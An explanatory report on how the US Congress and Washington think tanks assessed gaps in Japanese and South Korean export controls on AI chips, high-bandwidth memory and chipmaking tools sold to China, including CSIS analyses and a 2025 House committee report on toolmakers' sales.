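# How the US Congress and think tanks judged gaps in Japanese and Korean chip controls

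## American, Japanese and Korean controls on chips for China

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to hold back Chinese artificial intelligence by restricting China's access to advanced chips, the memory used in AI systems and the machines that make both. Japanese and South Korean companies also sell many of these goods, but under export laws narrower than the American ones. Analysts in Washington and a House of Representatives committee have treated that difference as a gap in American policy, and in early December 2026 Congress was debating a bill to close it.

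### The goods and who makes them

AI chips are processors that perform very many calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia and other American firms design the leading ones but mostly have other companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

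High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from idling. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, and South Korea has roughly half of the world's DRAM manufacturing capacity.

Chipmaking tools, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, print patterns on it, and etch, clean and inspect it. The five largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems that print the finest patterns. Many other tools have more than one supplier, and an American ban on these can fail. If Washington forbids Lam Research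 from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells the factory a comparable one, China still gets the machine and only Lam loses out. The industry calls such replacement sales backfill. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to be sure China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

### Four kinds of control

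Export controls can apply to a product, its buyer, its intended use or the work people do, and the United States uses all four types. List-based controls cover products that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the rules, lists by technical specification. In October 2022, BIS added four entries to the list for high-performance chips and for related tools and software.

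End-user controls apply to particular organisations. BIS imposes them mainly through its Entity List, and an exporter needs a licence to supply anyone on it. The list includes the telecoms company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with a product, which may itself be ordinary. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items that will help produce advanced chips in China. BIS first defined "advanced" as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage chips with 128 or more layers. It has since revised the definition.

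Services controls cover activities, such as repairing a machine, even when no controlled good crosses a border. An American engineer who supports advanced chip production in China needs a licence even if every tool in the factory is foreign. BIS based this requirement on its power to control support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that help with advanced chip production could amount to such support. Japan and South Korea also have services controls for weapons of mass destruction, but Allen and Goldston found that, as of March 2025, no ally in their survey interpreted these controls so broadly.

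How restrictive these controls are also depends on which buyers they cover and how officials treat licence applications. A country-wide control applies to every buyer in a country. For years the United States blocked sales of its best chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers in China have the same chips, and shell companies passed them on. The October 2022 rules ended that distinction for high-end AI chips by covering any entity operating in China. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it, so the licence requirement works in practice as a ban.

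### How American rules reach foreign factories

None of this would touch a machine built in Osaka or a memory chip made near Seoul without the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). It works roughly as follows:

1. A company outside the United States makes a product using American technology or software, or using equipment that is itself a product of American technology.
2. The product is of a type, and is going to a buyer or country, that the rule covers.
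3. The company then needs an American licence to ship it, although the product may never have been in the United States.

In December 2024 BIS widened the first step for chipmaking tools, so that a tool also meets it if it contains any American-origin chip. A chip counts as American-origin if it was made with American machines, which Allen and Goldston say covers effectively every chip in the world. The same revision exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the rule for chipmaking tools. South Korea was not exempted because, according to the Seoul newspaper Asia Business Daily, it had not yet adopted tool controls equivalent to the American ones.

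Neither Japan nor South Korea has a comparable rule of its own, and an episode between the two of them shows what that means. In July 2019 Japan took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners and began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, which chipmakers need. Japanese suppliers responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal. Japanese law applied to exports from Japan, and the chemicals no longer came from Japan. (Tokyo restored South Korea's preferential status in July 2023.)

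### Why allied lists follow Wassenaar

Most American allies built their export laws around lists that four groups of states draw up. Three of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological goods) and the Missile Technology Control Regime, deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It succeeded the Cold War committee through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc.

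Every member must consent before an item is added to a Wassenaar list. Members can usually add items only once a year, and the process can take up to three years even when it goes well. Russia is a member, so it can veto a control on advanced chipmaking tools for China, and the European Commission has recorded that Moscow blocked controls on emerging technologies there. The founding document also rules out naming China as a target, because it states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

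The same origin explains the scope of allied end-use controls, also called catch-all controls because they apply to unlisted goods. The multilateral groups devised them for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and national laws followed. In early 2025, Japan and South Korea had no equivalent of the American licence requirement for anything that helps to make advanced chips in China.

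A government can go further than Wassenaar if its own law permits. Japan can do so under Article 48 of its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which lets the government require a licence for goods whose export it considers an obstacle to international peace and security. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act gave the government less room until August 2024, because it tied the control list to the international regimes, and so in effect to items on which all members had agreed. An amendment that month added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which in principle allowed Seoul to adopt controls that only a smaller group of countries had accepted.

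### From October 2022 to early 2025

The United States imposed its chip controls on China first and alone, on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged these chips nearly as good for training AI models, and in October 2023 it extended the rules to many more chips and chipmaking tools.

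Between those two dates, Washington reportedly reached an understanding with Tokyo and The Hague. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tools in March 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued them on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023) gives the same dates. The economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan had no particular country in mind. Chinese buyers used the interval to buy more tools. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

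In September 2024, Japan extended its export controls to scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the newest generation of chips. On 17 January 2025, weeks after the American rules of December 2024 imposed controls on HBM, METI proposed controlling 21 more items.

South Korea had more to lose in the Chinese market. Roughly 60 percent of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, including companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. SK Hynix and Samsung had also put more than $20 billion into factories in Dalian and Xi'an. After the 2024 amendment, South Korea's trade ministry prepared a longer control list. Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers* gave quantum computers, ultra-low-temperature cooling systems and 3D printing as examples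 and did not mention chipmaking tools. The ministry published a decree with 21 new items on 28 February 2025, according to the *Republic of Korea* entry in Global Trade Alert, a trade-policy database. In March, Allen and Goldston still judged that South Korea had imposed no restrictions on advanced chip technology beyond those of the multilateral regimes.

### Japan's rules at the end of 2026

Japan has since carried out the January 2025 proposal and amended its rules twice more. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese company that sells export-control software, gives the fullest account in English. Its dates for May 2025 and February 2026 match those in the ministry's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (METI, 2025) and *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (METI, 2025).

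| In force since | What Japan added |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking tools: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment, 1 for inspection |
| 28 May 2025 | Licences for "critical and emerging" items, 21 by the press's count, among them items connected with gate-all-around chips, quantum computers, and nanoimprint and mask-writing tools |
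| 9 October 2025 | A duty on exporters to check end use and end user for designated chips and inspection equipment that are not on the control list |
| 14 February 2026 | Licences for modules and equipment containing large programmable chips (FPGAs, whose circuits the user can reconfigure) |

Japan's list-based controls apply to all destinations, but licensing procedures differ by country. Exporters can use bulk licences, which have simpler procedures, for 42 countries and regions. They need an individual licence to ship listed tools to the roughly 160 others, including China, and METI will not grant one where it sees a risk of military diversion. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. However, Hamamoto describes a high bar for advanced tools bound for China, so Japanese licensing may be closer to American licensing in practice than the legal texts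 suggest.

Of the four amendments, only the October 2025 one resembles the American end-user and end-use controls, and it covers quite ordinary chips. The test is still whether goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons; making advanced chips is not in itself a ground for refusal. Alongside the change, METI enlarged its End User List by 87 names to 835 and for the first time included organisations of concern for conventional weapons. Listing calls for closer checks but is not a finding of wrongdoing. None of the four amendments restricts services as the American controls do.

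Sources differ on whether the programmable-chip entry came from an international agreement. METI announced it under a general heading about agreements in the international regimes. Hamamoto (2026), correcting an earlier version of *Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)*, cites CISTEC, Japan's export-control information centre, as saying that Wassenaar had not agreed the item. CISTEC's statement is probably more reliable because it concerns this entry specifically. If it is right, Japan has again gone beyond the Wassenaar lists, as it did in 2023.

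A further draft was open for public comment from 19 October to 18 November 2026. It would, for instance, reword the entry for a type of oscilloscope. As of early November, METI had not set a date for adopting it.

### South Korea's rules at the end of 2026

South Korea now has list-based controls on both AI chips and chipmaking tools. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a note by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), describes a revision that the trade ministry proposed on 13 July 2026 and lists the codes already in use, which are 3A901 to 3A903 for chips and 3B901 to 3B904 for tools. BKL gives no date for these codes. They may come from the February 2025 decree or a later one. If they come from the February 2025 decree, the CSIS survey was out of date on this point when it appeared.

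The existing entry for AI chips covers those with a total processing performance (a standard measure of computing power) of at least 6,000 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The July proposal would drop the connection speed condition, so powerful chips with slower connections to other chips would need a licence for the first time. The ministry also proposed adding equipment for growing silicon and silicon-germanium layers, more lithography machines, the protective membranes used in EUV lithography, and eight kinds of deposition equipment. Several of these, such as tools for atomic-layer deposition and for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, correspond to types that Japan listed in 2023. The changes that BKL describes do not include HBM.

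The ministry expected the revision to take effect on 1 September 2026. BKL was writing on 4 August, while the comment period was still open, so only the older codes are certain to have been in force. There are still signs of stricter practice. *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026), published in the Turkish business daily *Dünya* on 15 September, reported that some South Korean permits for chip equipment that once took days were taking more than two months. It also reported that companies were redesigning products to stay outside the restrictions, at an added cost of up to 20 percent. The delays suggest that officials are applying controls on tools, but do not show which version of the list they were using.

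South Korea also has an industrial-technology statute, separate from its export-control law, that requires companies to get ministry approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". The government has used it to stop transfers to China that would have hurt Korean competitiveness, and the statute does not require a link to weapons. The catch-all control is narrower. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), a law-firm newsletter of 4 September, still defines it by the risk that goods will contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. In July the ministry proposed a revised classification form on which exporters of catch-all items would choose among five destinations: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus.

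## CSIS on the December 2024 rules and the gaps in Korean and Japanese law

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration imposed its first country-wide restrictions on HBM for China and widened its controls on chipmaking tools. Companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the changes. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, assessed the package that month in the think tank's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. He supported its aims but thought it came late, and he blamed its gaps on both allied governments and Washington.

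### High-bandwidth memory

Until then, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell HBM to most Chinese customers without an American licence. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 covered AI processors for all of China but memory only for certain buyers and uses, which CSIS judged too narrow to matter strategically. Huawei could design its own Ascend AI chips and buy the memory for them abroad, mostly from Samsung. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Few other firms could supply it, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

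In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, urged South Korea to keep its HBM for itself and its allies and to join the controls on China, as The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance* reported. Three months later BIS used American law instead, adding HBM to the control-list entry for AI chips. This brought the memory under an existing Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with some American equipment, so they now needed an American licence to ship HBM from South Korea to China. The requirement also applies to Chinese companies' purchases elsewhere, so Huawei, for example, cannot avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

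The test is "memory bandwidth density", a memory stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. CSIS puts the threshold for the country-wide control at 3.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it at 2 in the rule itself, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure. Between 2 and 3.3, a seller can use a licence exception under certain conditions. For a hypothetical package of 100 square millimetres, the licence requirement would start above 200 gigabytes per second and the exception would end at 330. BIS used density rather than bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

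CSIS reports that HBM2, which dates from 2016, falls below 3.3 and that every later generation exceeds that figure, based on an analysis by a co-editor of the trade publication The Next Platform. The publication's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* cautions that the stack areas behind the calculation are unknown. However, officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through, so at least the HBM2 result is probably right.

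The conditions for using the exception are strict:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country.
- It must sell directly to the company that designs the finished chip and ship the memory straight to the packaging plant.
- The finished chip must generally stay below the American limits for AI processors.
- A Chinese-owned packaging plant must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks and has to investigate if more than 1 percent are unaccounted for.

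CSIS at one point lists "legally acquired HBM2" among Huawei's remaining sources of memory for AI chips. This seems inconsistent with these terms, which rule out chips as powerful as the ones the controls target. CSIS also slightly overstates the ban on advanced HBM by describing it as covering sales to any customer in China. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers but presumes approval for foreign-owned companies operating there.

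The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the combined chip's main function is processing. Only the limits for processors apply to such a chip. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with the October 2023 rules, contained HBM3. In December 2024 Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, although no one could sell HBM3 by itself to a Chinese company without a licence. CSIS reaches the same conclusion but quotes the wrong sentence of the rule, one that extends the control to memory attached to a control interface. The market researcher TrendForce expected memory makers to respond to the rules by supplying more HBM for the H20 (*Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development*, 2024). The burden therefore fell mainly on Chinese chip designers, and Korean memory could still reach China inside American products.

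That may help explain Seoul's calm response. The industry ministry said that the impact on South Korea would be "limited", according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. China took about 20 percent of Samsung's HBM exports, while SK Hynix sold mostly to the United States. The analyst Ray Wang wrote in a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that he expected the control to constrain Chinese AI development (Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*). The essay *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* focuses more on the alliance, arguing that South Korea hedges between the United States and China and that inconsistent or poorly coordinated American controls could weaken its cooperation. The ministry's statement shows no sign of such damage, but the ministry had reason to play down bad news for the country's largest exporters on the day it broke.

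### One chip in a machine, and 33 exempt countries

For chipmaking tools, BIS's test was whether a machine contains a chip made with American equipment. Exporters do not have to trace each chip, because BIS treats the presence of any chip in a listed type of tool as a "red flag" that the American rule applies, which the exporter must resolve before shipping. The law firm Covington called this a new approach, because a foreign product could now fall under American law because of how a foreign component was made. According to CSIS, in 2024 even a tool that a Chinese firm had built entirely with Chinese-made chips would have met the test. Washington did not expect Chinese firms to comply. It aimed the rule at American companies with factories abroad and at foreign ones such as Tokyo Electron and South Korea's SEMES, which have much to lose from breaking American law.

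BIS controls two lists of tools. The tools on the shorter list are useful mainly for advanced chips, and BIS restricts them for all of China. The longer list includes many node-agnostic tools, which can make both older and advanced chips. Foreign-made tools on the longer list need a licence only if the sale involves a Chinese company that BIS has marked with "footnote 5" on its Entity List. BIS initially marked 16 companies this way.

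The exemption for 33 countries, including Japan, leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. CSIS presents it as a reward for allies that align their controls with the American ones, but the rule exempts exporters in the 33 countries without requiring their governments to match those controls. Other countries can qualify for an exemption from the country-wide restrictions only if they list the same tools and apply the same licensing policy as the United States. BIS said that governments of the 33 belong to the multilateral regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern". Japan therefore qualified because it could control the tools, whether or not it did. If Japan does not list a tool, a company can ship it from Japan to China without an American licence under these rules, even where an American competitor could not.

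The exemption depends on where the exporter is, not where its parent company is headquartered, so a Japanese company's shipments of advanced tools from a factory in Malaysia are not exempt. CSIS saw this as an advantage for allied governments because it gives their toolmakers less reason to move production abroad. ASML, a Dutch toolmaker, had threatened to leave the Netherlands in early 2024.

South Korean toolmakers are smaller, but CSIS considered them a serious backfill risk for some deposition tools. It described their exports as "fully subject" to the new rules, which is true only for the shorter list. For the longer list, South Korea is in a group of partner countries whose exporters need a licence for only one category of tool, and do not need even that licence if their government has equivalent controls on the category.

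Officials told CSIS that the prospect of an exemption gave South Korea an incentive to join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in restricting tools. CSIS thought Seoul might also be content to let American law apply, since China would then have less reason to retaliate against it. Seoul has since put chipmaking tools on its own list, which is consistent with the incentive, but the changes that the law firm BKL described in 2026 do not include HBM, which better fits a preference for leaving controls to American law. The rule may help to explain the difference, because it offers an exemption only for tools, although Allen and Goldston later wrote that equivalent Korean controls might earn one for both tools and HBM. A Korean control on HBM would therefore have risked Chinese retaliation without removing the American licence requirement. This is an inference from the rule, and Seoul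 may have had other reasons.

### Gaps that CSIS blamed on Washington

CSIS considered delay one of the greatest weaknesses of American policy. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM would probably be restricted next, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August, four months before the December rule. The United States and its allies had updated their controls about once a year, while Chinese buyers could respond within weeks. Allied delays had the same effect. China's tool imports surged in June and July 2023. Japan and the Netherlands had announced their controls in March, but Japan's took effect only on 23 July and the Dutch ones in September. The import totals do not separate stockpiling from the ordinary growth of Chinese chip factories, so they are weaker evidence of stockpiling than the timing of the HBM purchases.

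CSIS's second complaint was that BIS had left CXMT, China's strongest DRAM maker, off the Entity List. CXMT's capacity had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and CSIS thought it was one of only two Chinese firms with a credible path to advanced HBM. CXMT lacked EUV machines, but this mattered less for a memory maker than for a processor maker, since Micron was competitive in most memory markets without them. The December rules restricted equipment for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of an HBM stack, but CXMT had reportedly begun buying HBM equipment in February 2024.

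BIS could also restrict sales to CXMT through its new definition of advanced DRAM, which replaced the 18-nanometre limit with limits on memory density (above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre) and on the size of each memory cell. The old definition did not cover HBM. Under the new one, American suppliers need a licence for items they know will help to make HBM in China, even if the buyer is not on the Entity List. CSIS doubted that such end-use controls worked well, because a buyer can lie about its plans. It quoted a claim by SemiAnalysis that SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, had bought tools for 28-nanometre production and used them at 7 nanometres.

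CSIS thought CXMT was left off the list because of commercial pressure, since the company's expansion meant large orders that toolmakers did not want to lose. It also cited an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report, based on sources in China's chip supply chain, that Tokyo had argued forcefully against listing CXMT. CSIS added that Japan might have said it would keep approving sales to the company whatever Washington did. In that case, a listing would have shifted orders from American toolmakers to Japanese ones. This is speculation based on an anonymously sourced report, so it is weak evidence of what Tokyo did. CSIS's account covers CXMT's status in December 2024, not whether BIS has listed the company since.

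The third complaint concerned XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC and reportedly Huawei's main partner for producing HBM. BIS put XMC on the Entity List but let suppliers use a new licence exception to ship it less sensitive tools, as long as it does not use them to make advanced chips. CSIS expected XMC to order equipment for older chips and later switch it to HBM. Industry sources had told CSIS that YMTC's network was still getting most American equipment through shell companies, despite YMTC's listing in 2022.

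The exception requires suppliers to notify BIS 45 days before a shipment, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the tools are not making advanced chips. The advance notice gives BIS a chance to object before a tool ships. After installation, however, BIS depends on suppliers, who may see only what XMC shows them. XMC had not been on the list before, so even CSIS accepted that the new rules were technically stricter.

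CSIS also criticised BIS's advisory opinions, letters telling a company how the rules apply to a particular case. BIS generally writes them without consulting other departments and rarely publishes them. Industry sources said the opinions had done much to expand legal tool exports to China in recent years.

### What Korean and Japanese law lacked

Allen and Goldston's comparison of allied laws, published three months later, deals with the gaps that Washington could not close by itself. It draws on Senate testimony from February 2023 by Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, who named three defects in the controls that Japan and the Netherlands were about to adopt:

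1. Japanese and Dutch citizens could still support advanced chip production in China.
2. Neither country would have end-user controls like the Entity List.
3. Neither would specifically restrict what its companies supplied to makers of chipmaking tools in China.

As a result, Wolf said, Japanese and Dutch companies could sell goods and services that their American competitors could not. He said this before either government published its rules, but Allen and Goldston still considered his description accurate two years later.

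Japan has since done more about the second defect than about the other two, by enlarging its End User List, but making advanced chips is still not grounds for listing. South Korea's equivalent list was even narrower in early 2025. It covered only parties under UN Security Council sanctions, which China can veto.

The third defect could matter most in the long run because foreign components help Chinese firms build their own tools. In December 2024, CSIS cited this gap as one reason BIS added so many Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List. It hoped the additions would also guide Japanese and Dutch officials, who have fewer staff to investigate buyers, but that only works if their governments choose to follow the American list.

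Allen and Goldston also argued that a control list is easy to evade without a rule like the FDPR. They cited Japanese chemical makers that moved production to South Korea after Tokyo's 2019 restrictions. The comparison with chipmaking tools is imperfect, since production of a complex machine with thousands of suppliers is probably harder to move than a chemical process. The December 2024 US rules also close part of this loophole for Japan by covering advanced tools that Japanese companies ship from most countries outside the 33, so Japanese law matters most for exports from Japan itself.

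### Authority, capacity and will

Allen and Goldston write that effective export controls require legal authority, the capacity to enforce them and the political will to use both. They found that allies' powers were much narrower than US powers and that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. But they wrote that allies have "most or all of the legal authorities they would need" to tighten their controls on AI technology.

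The two claims can be reconciled if "most" is right and "all" is not. Japan needed no new law to list 23 types of tools in 2023. Allen and Goldston think that allies could also restrict services by reinterpreting their existing powers over weapons of mass destruction. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the officials used existing powers for restrictions they had thought would need new legislation. For an equivalent of the FDPR, however, Allen and Goldston urge allies to pass new laws if necessary.

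The argument fits Japan better than South Korea, where political will would not have been enough before the August 2024 amendment. The amended law still refers to multilateral cooperation, which suggests that South Korea can act with a small group of countries but perhaps not alone. South Korea's later controls on tools show that it had enough authority to impose them, whether from the amendment or from some other power.

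Allen and Goldston cite former American officials who said that allied governments did not see the security case for the controls. Japan also had a clear commercial reason to oppose them, since China bought about half of its exports of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024. When Japan proposed further controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". South Korea had similar fears, and had at first stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014, although it joined those of 2022. In September 2024 its trade minister, Inkyo Cheong, said that "economic security requires more than unilateral action". Allen and Goldston took this as openness to new controls outside the traditional regimes, but it could equally be a complaint about American controls.

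There is less evidence on enforcement capacity. BIS received $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export-control office in 2025, yet Estevez said BIS's data tools were inadequate. These budgets don't show how well Japan or South Korea could enforce stricter rules.

Tokyo did not reject the general diagnosis. In April 2024 METI had said the traditional framework was at a "turning point" and recommended more agile cooperation with other countries. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed to keep discussing how to align their policies. In October 2024, however, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had written to Japan's ambassador to request "urgent action" on the flow of Japanese chipmaking tools to China.

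## The House Select Committee's 2025 report on tool sales to China

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, on 15 October 2024. They warned that if Tokyo did not act on their request, Washington could impose its own curbs on Japanese companies or deny American chip subsidies to toolmakers that sold to China, according to The Japan Times (2024). They also wrote to the Dutch government, and told both governments that shared controls would lose their effect if they took "a year or more to update".

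On 8 November, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) asked each of the five largest toolmakers for its Chinese revenue since fiscal 2022, its top 30 customers in China and its applications for US export licences. It also asked about sales to companies on any of three US government lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. The committee wanted two totals for these sales, one for every company now on a list and one for those already listed when the sale took place. Much of the committee's later argument depends on the difference between these totals.

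The House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future* on 7 October 2025. All five companies cooperated, and the committee took their figures as accurate. It did not look for illegal activity and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. Each company told the committee that it complied with export controls or had sufficient procedures to do so.

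### Sales to restricted companies

China spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in fiscal 2024, according to *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release for the report. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. State-owned buyers accounted for 69 percent of the Chinese total, up from 42 percent in 2022.

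Lam Research and KLA depended on Chinese customers almost as much as Tokyo Electron did, so these totals do not show allied companies pushing American ones out of China. The disparity appears in sales to what the committee calls restricted entities, which are companies on any of the three lists and their known affiliates.

| Toolmaker | China's share of revenue, fiscal 2024 | Sales to companies already restricted at the time of sale, fiscal 2024 |
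|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | 36% | $2.98 billion |
| Lam Research | 42% | $786 million for the three US firms together |
| KLA | 41% | (included above) |
| Applied Materials | 36% | (included above) |

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the American firms' sales to companies already under restriction fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. One of the report's footnotes instead gives a 16 percent increase for the American firms. The footnote is probably wrong, because the percentages in the main text match the dollar amounts there.

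A second comparison is more persuasive because it holds the customers constant. Companies that were restricted by February 2025 accounted for 20 percent of Lam and KLA's 2024 revenue and 19 percent of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. Sales made after the buyer had been listed accounted for 2 percent of revenue for the American pair and 9 percent for the foreign pair. An American listing evidently held back American suppliers much more than foreign ones.

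It is harder to say how much of this was backfill. ASML has no real American competitor in lithography, so most of its $2.98 billion did not replace anything an American company would have sold. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms, which is why the committee considered it the greater concern. Its $1.23 billion is an upper limit on its backfill, because the company also makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the printed patterns, and the committee names no American rival for those machines. The report does not break down sales to restricted companies by type of tool.

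### Tokyo Electron's Chinese customers

The committee's percentages make it possible to work out how much Tokyo Electron sold to Chinese companies before the United States listed them:

1. Sales of $1.23 billion to companies already restricted made up 21.3 percent of its Chinese revenue. That revenue was therefore about $5.8 billion (1.23 ÷ 0.213).
2. Companies restricted by February 2025 supplied 51.3 percent of it, or about $3 billion.
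3. The difference, some $1.7 billion, came from companies that the United States listed only after Tokyo Electron had sold to them.

The company's accounts match the committee's figure. Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd* gives net sales of 1.8305 trillion yen for the year to March 2024, and 44 percent of that is $5.7 billion at the committee's exchange rate. Tokyo Electron's "fiscal 2024" therefore ended eight months before the American rules of December 2024.

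Those rules put three large customers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, on the Entity List. All three had been among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. In October 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had told the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a secret chip network run by Huawei. They may account for much of the $1.7 billion, although the committee does not publish sales by customer. Some of the rest may have gone to companies that American firms could supply too. For example, the memory maker CXMT counts as restricted because it is on the Defense Department's list, which does not itself ban exports.

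### Whether orders moved to substitute firms

The committee concluded that when sales to named Chinese companies are banned, allied suppliers make those sales instead, and Chinese companies not yet listed buy American tools in place of the listed ones. Its main evidence for the shift to unlisted buyers is Lam's sales. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee wrote that Lam "may have shifted some sales" to substitute buyers.

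The second total includes the first, so sales to companies listed later grew by more than the committee's $2 billion. Without the buyers already under restriction, sales were roughly $0.4 billion in 2023 and $3.3 billion in 2024. That growth is more than three times what Lam lost among listed buyers, so redirected orders can account for at most a third of it. New factories buying their first equipment probably account for much of the rest. The starting year was also unusual, with restricted companies supplying 7.5 percent of Lam's worldwide revenue in 2023 and around 3 percent in 2024. The committee does not explain the jump in 2023.

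Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because it could sell to most listed companies without an American licence, so its customers had less reason to order through a substitute. Its sales still moved in the same direction. Companies already restricted supplied 24.6 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 21.3 percent in 2024, while the share from all those restricted by February 2025 rose from 47.2 to 51.3 percent. Lam's share from companies already restricted fell much further, from 29 to 7 percent. American licensing therefore probably moved some orders, on top of an expansion by newer Chinese firms that would have happened anyway.

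The larger totals are harder to interpret because they apply a later list to earlier purchases. BIS lists chipmakers once they look capable enough to be dangerous, and by then they have usually bought a lot of equipment. The companies on a February 2025 list are therefore likely to show rapid growth in past purchases, whether or not they were standing in for other buyers. The committee replied that these companies were probably already doing what later got them listed. That is a reasonable criticism of how slowly the US lists companies, but it is not evidence that suppliers were avoiding a restriction.

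The $786 million for the American firms is also uncertain. Applied Materials reported its sales to companies listed as of November 2024, even if they weren't listed when it sold to them, which could make its contribution too high. It also left out sales to their affiliates, which could make it too low.

### American licences and missing Korean data

The US government itself approved some sales to restricted companies. When BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker, which the committee does not name, filed 196 licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS also approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 applications and denied 5. The committee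 did not know which items the licences covered, but thought they were very unlikely to be advanced tools. If Japan had copied the American policy on SMIC exactly, it might well have approved many similar sales by Tokyo Electron.

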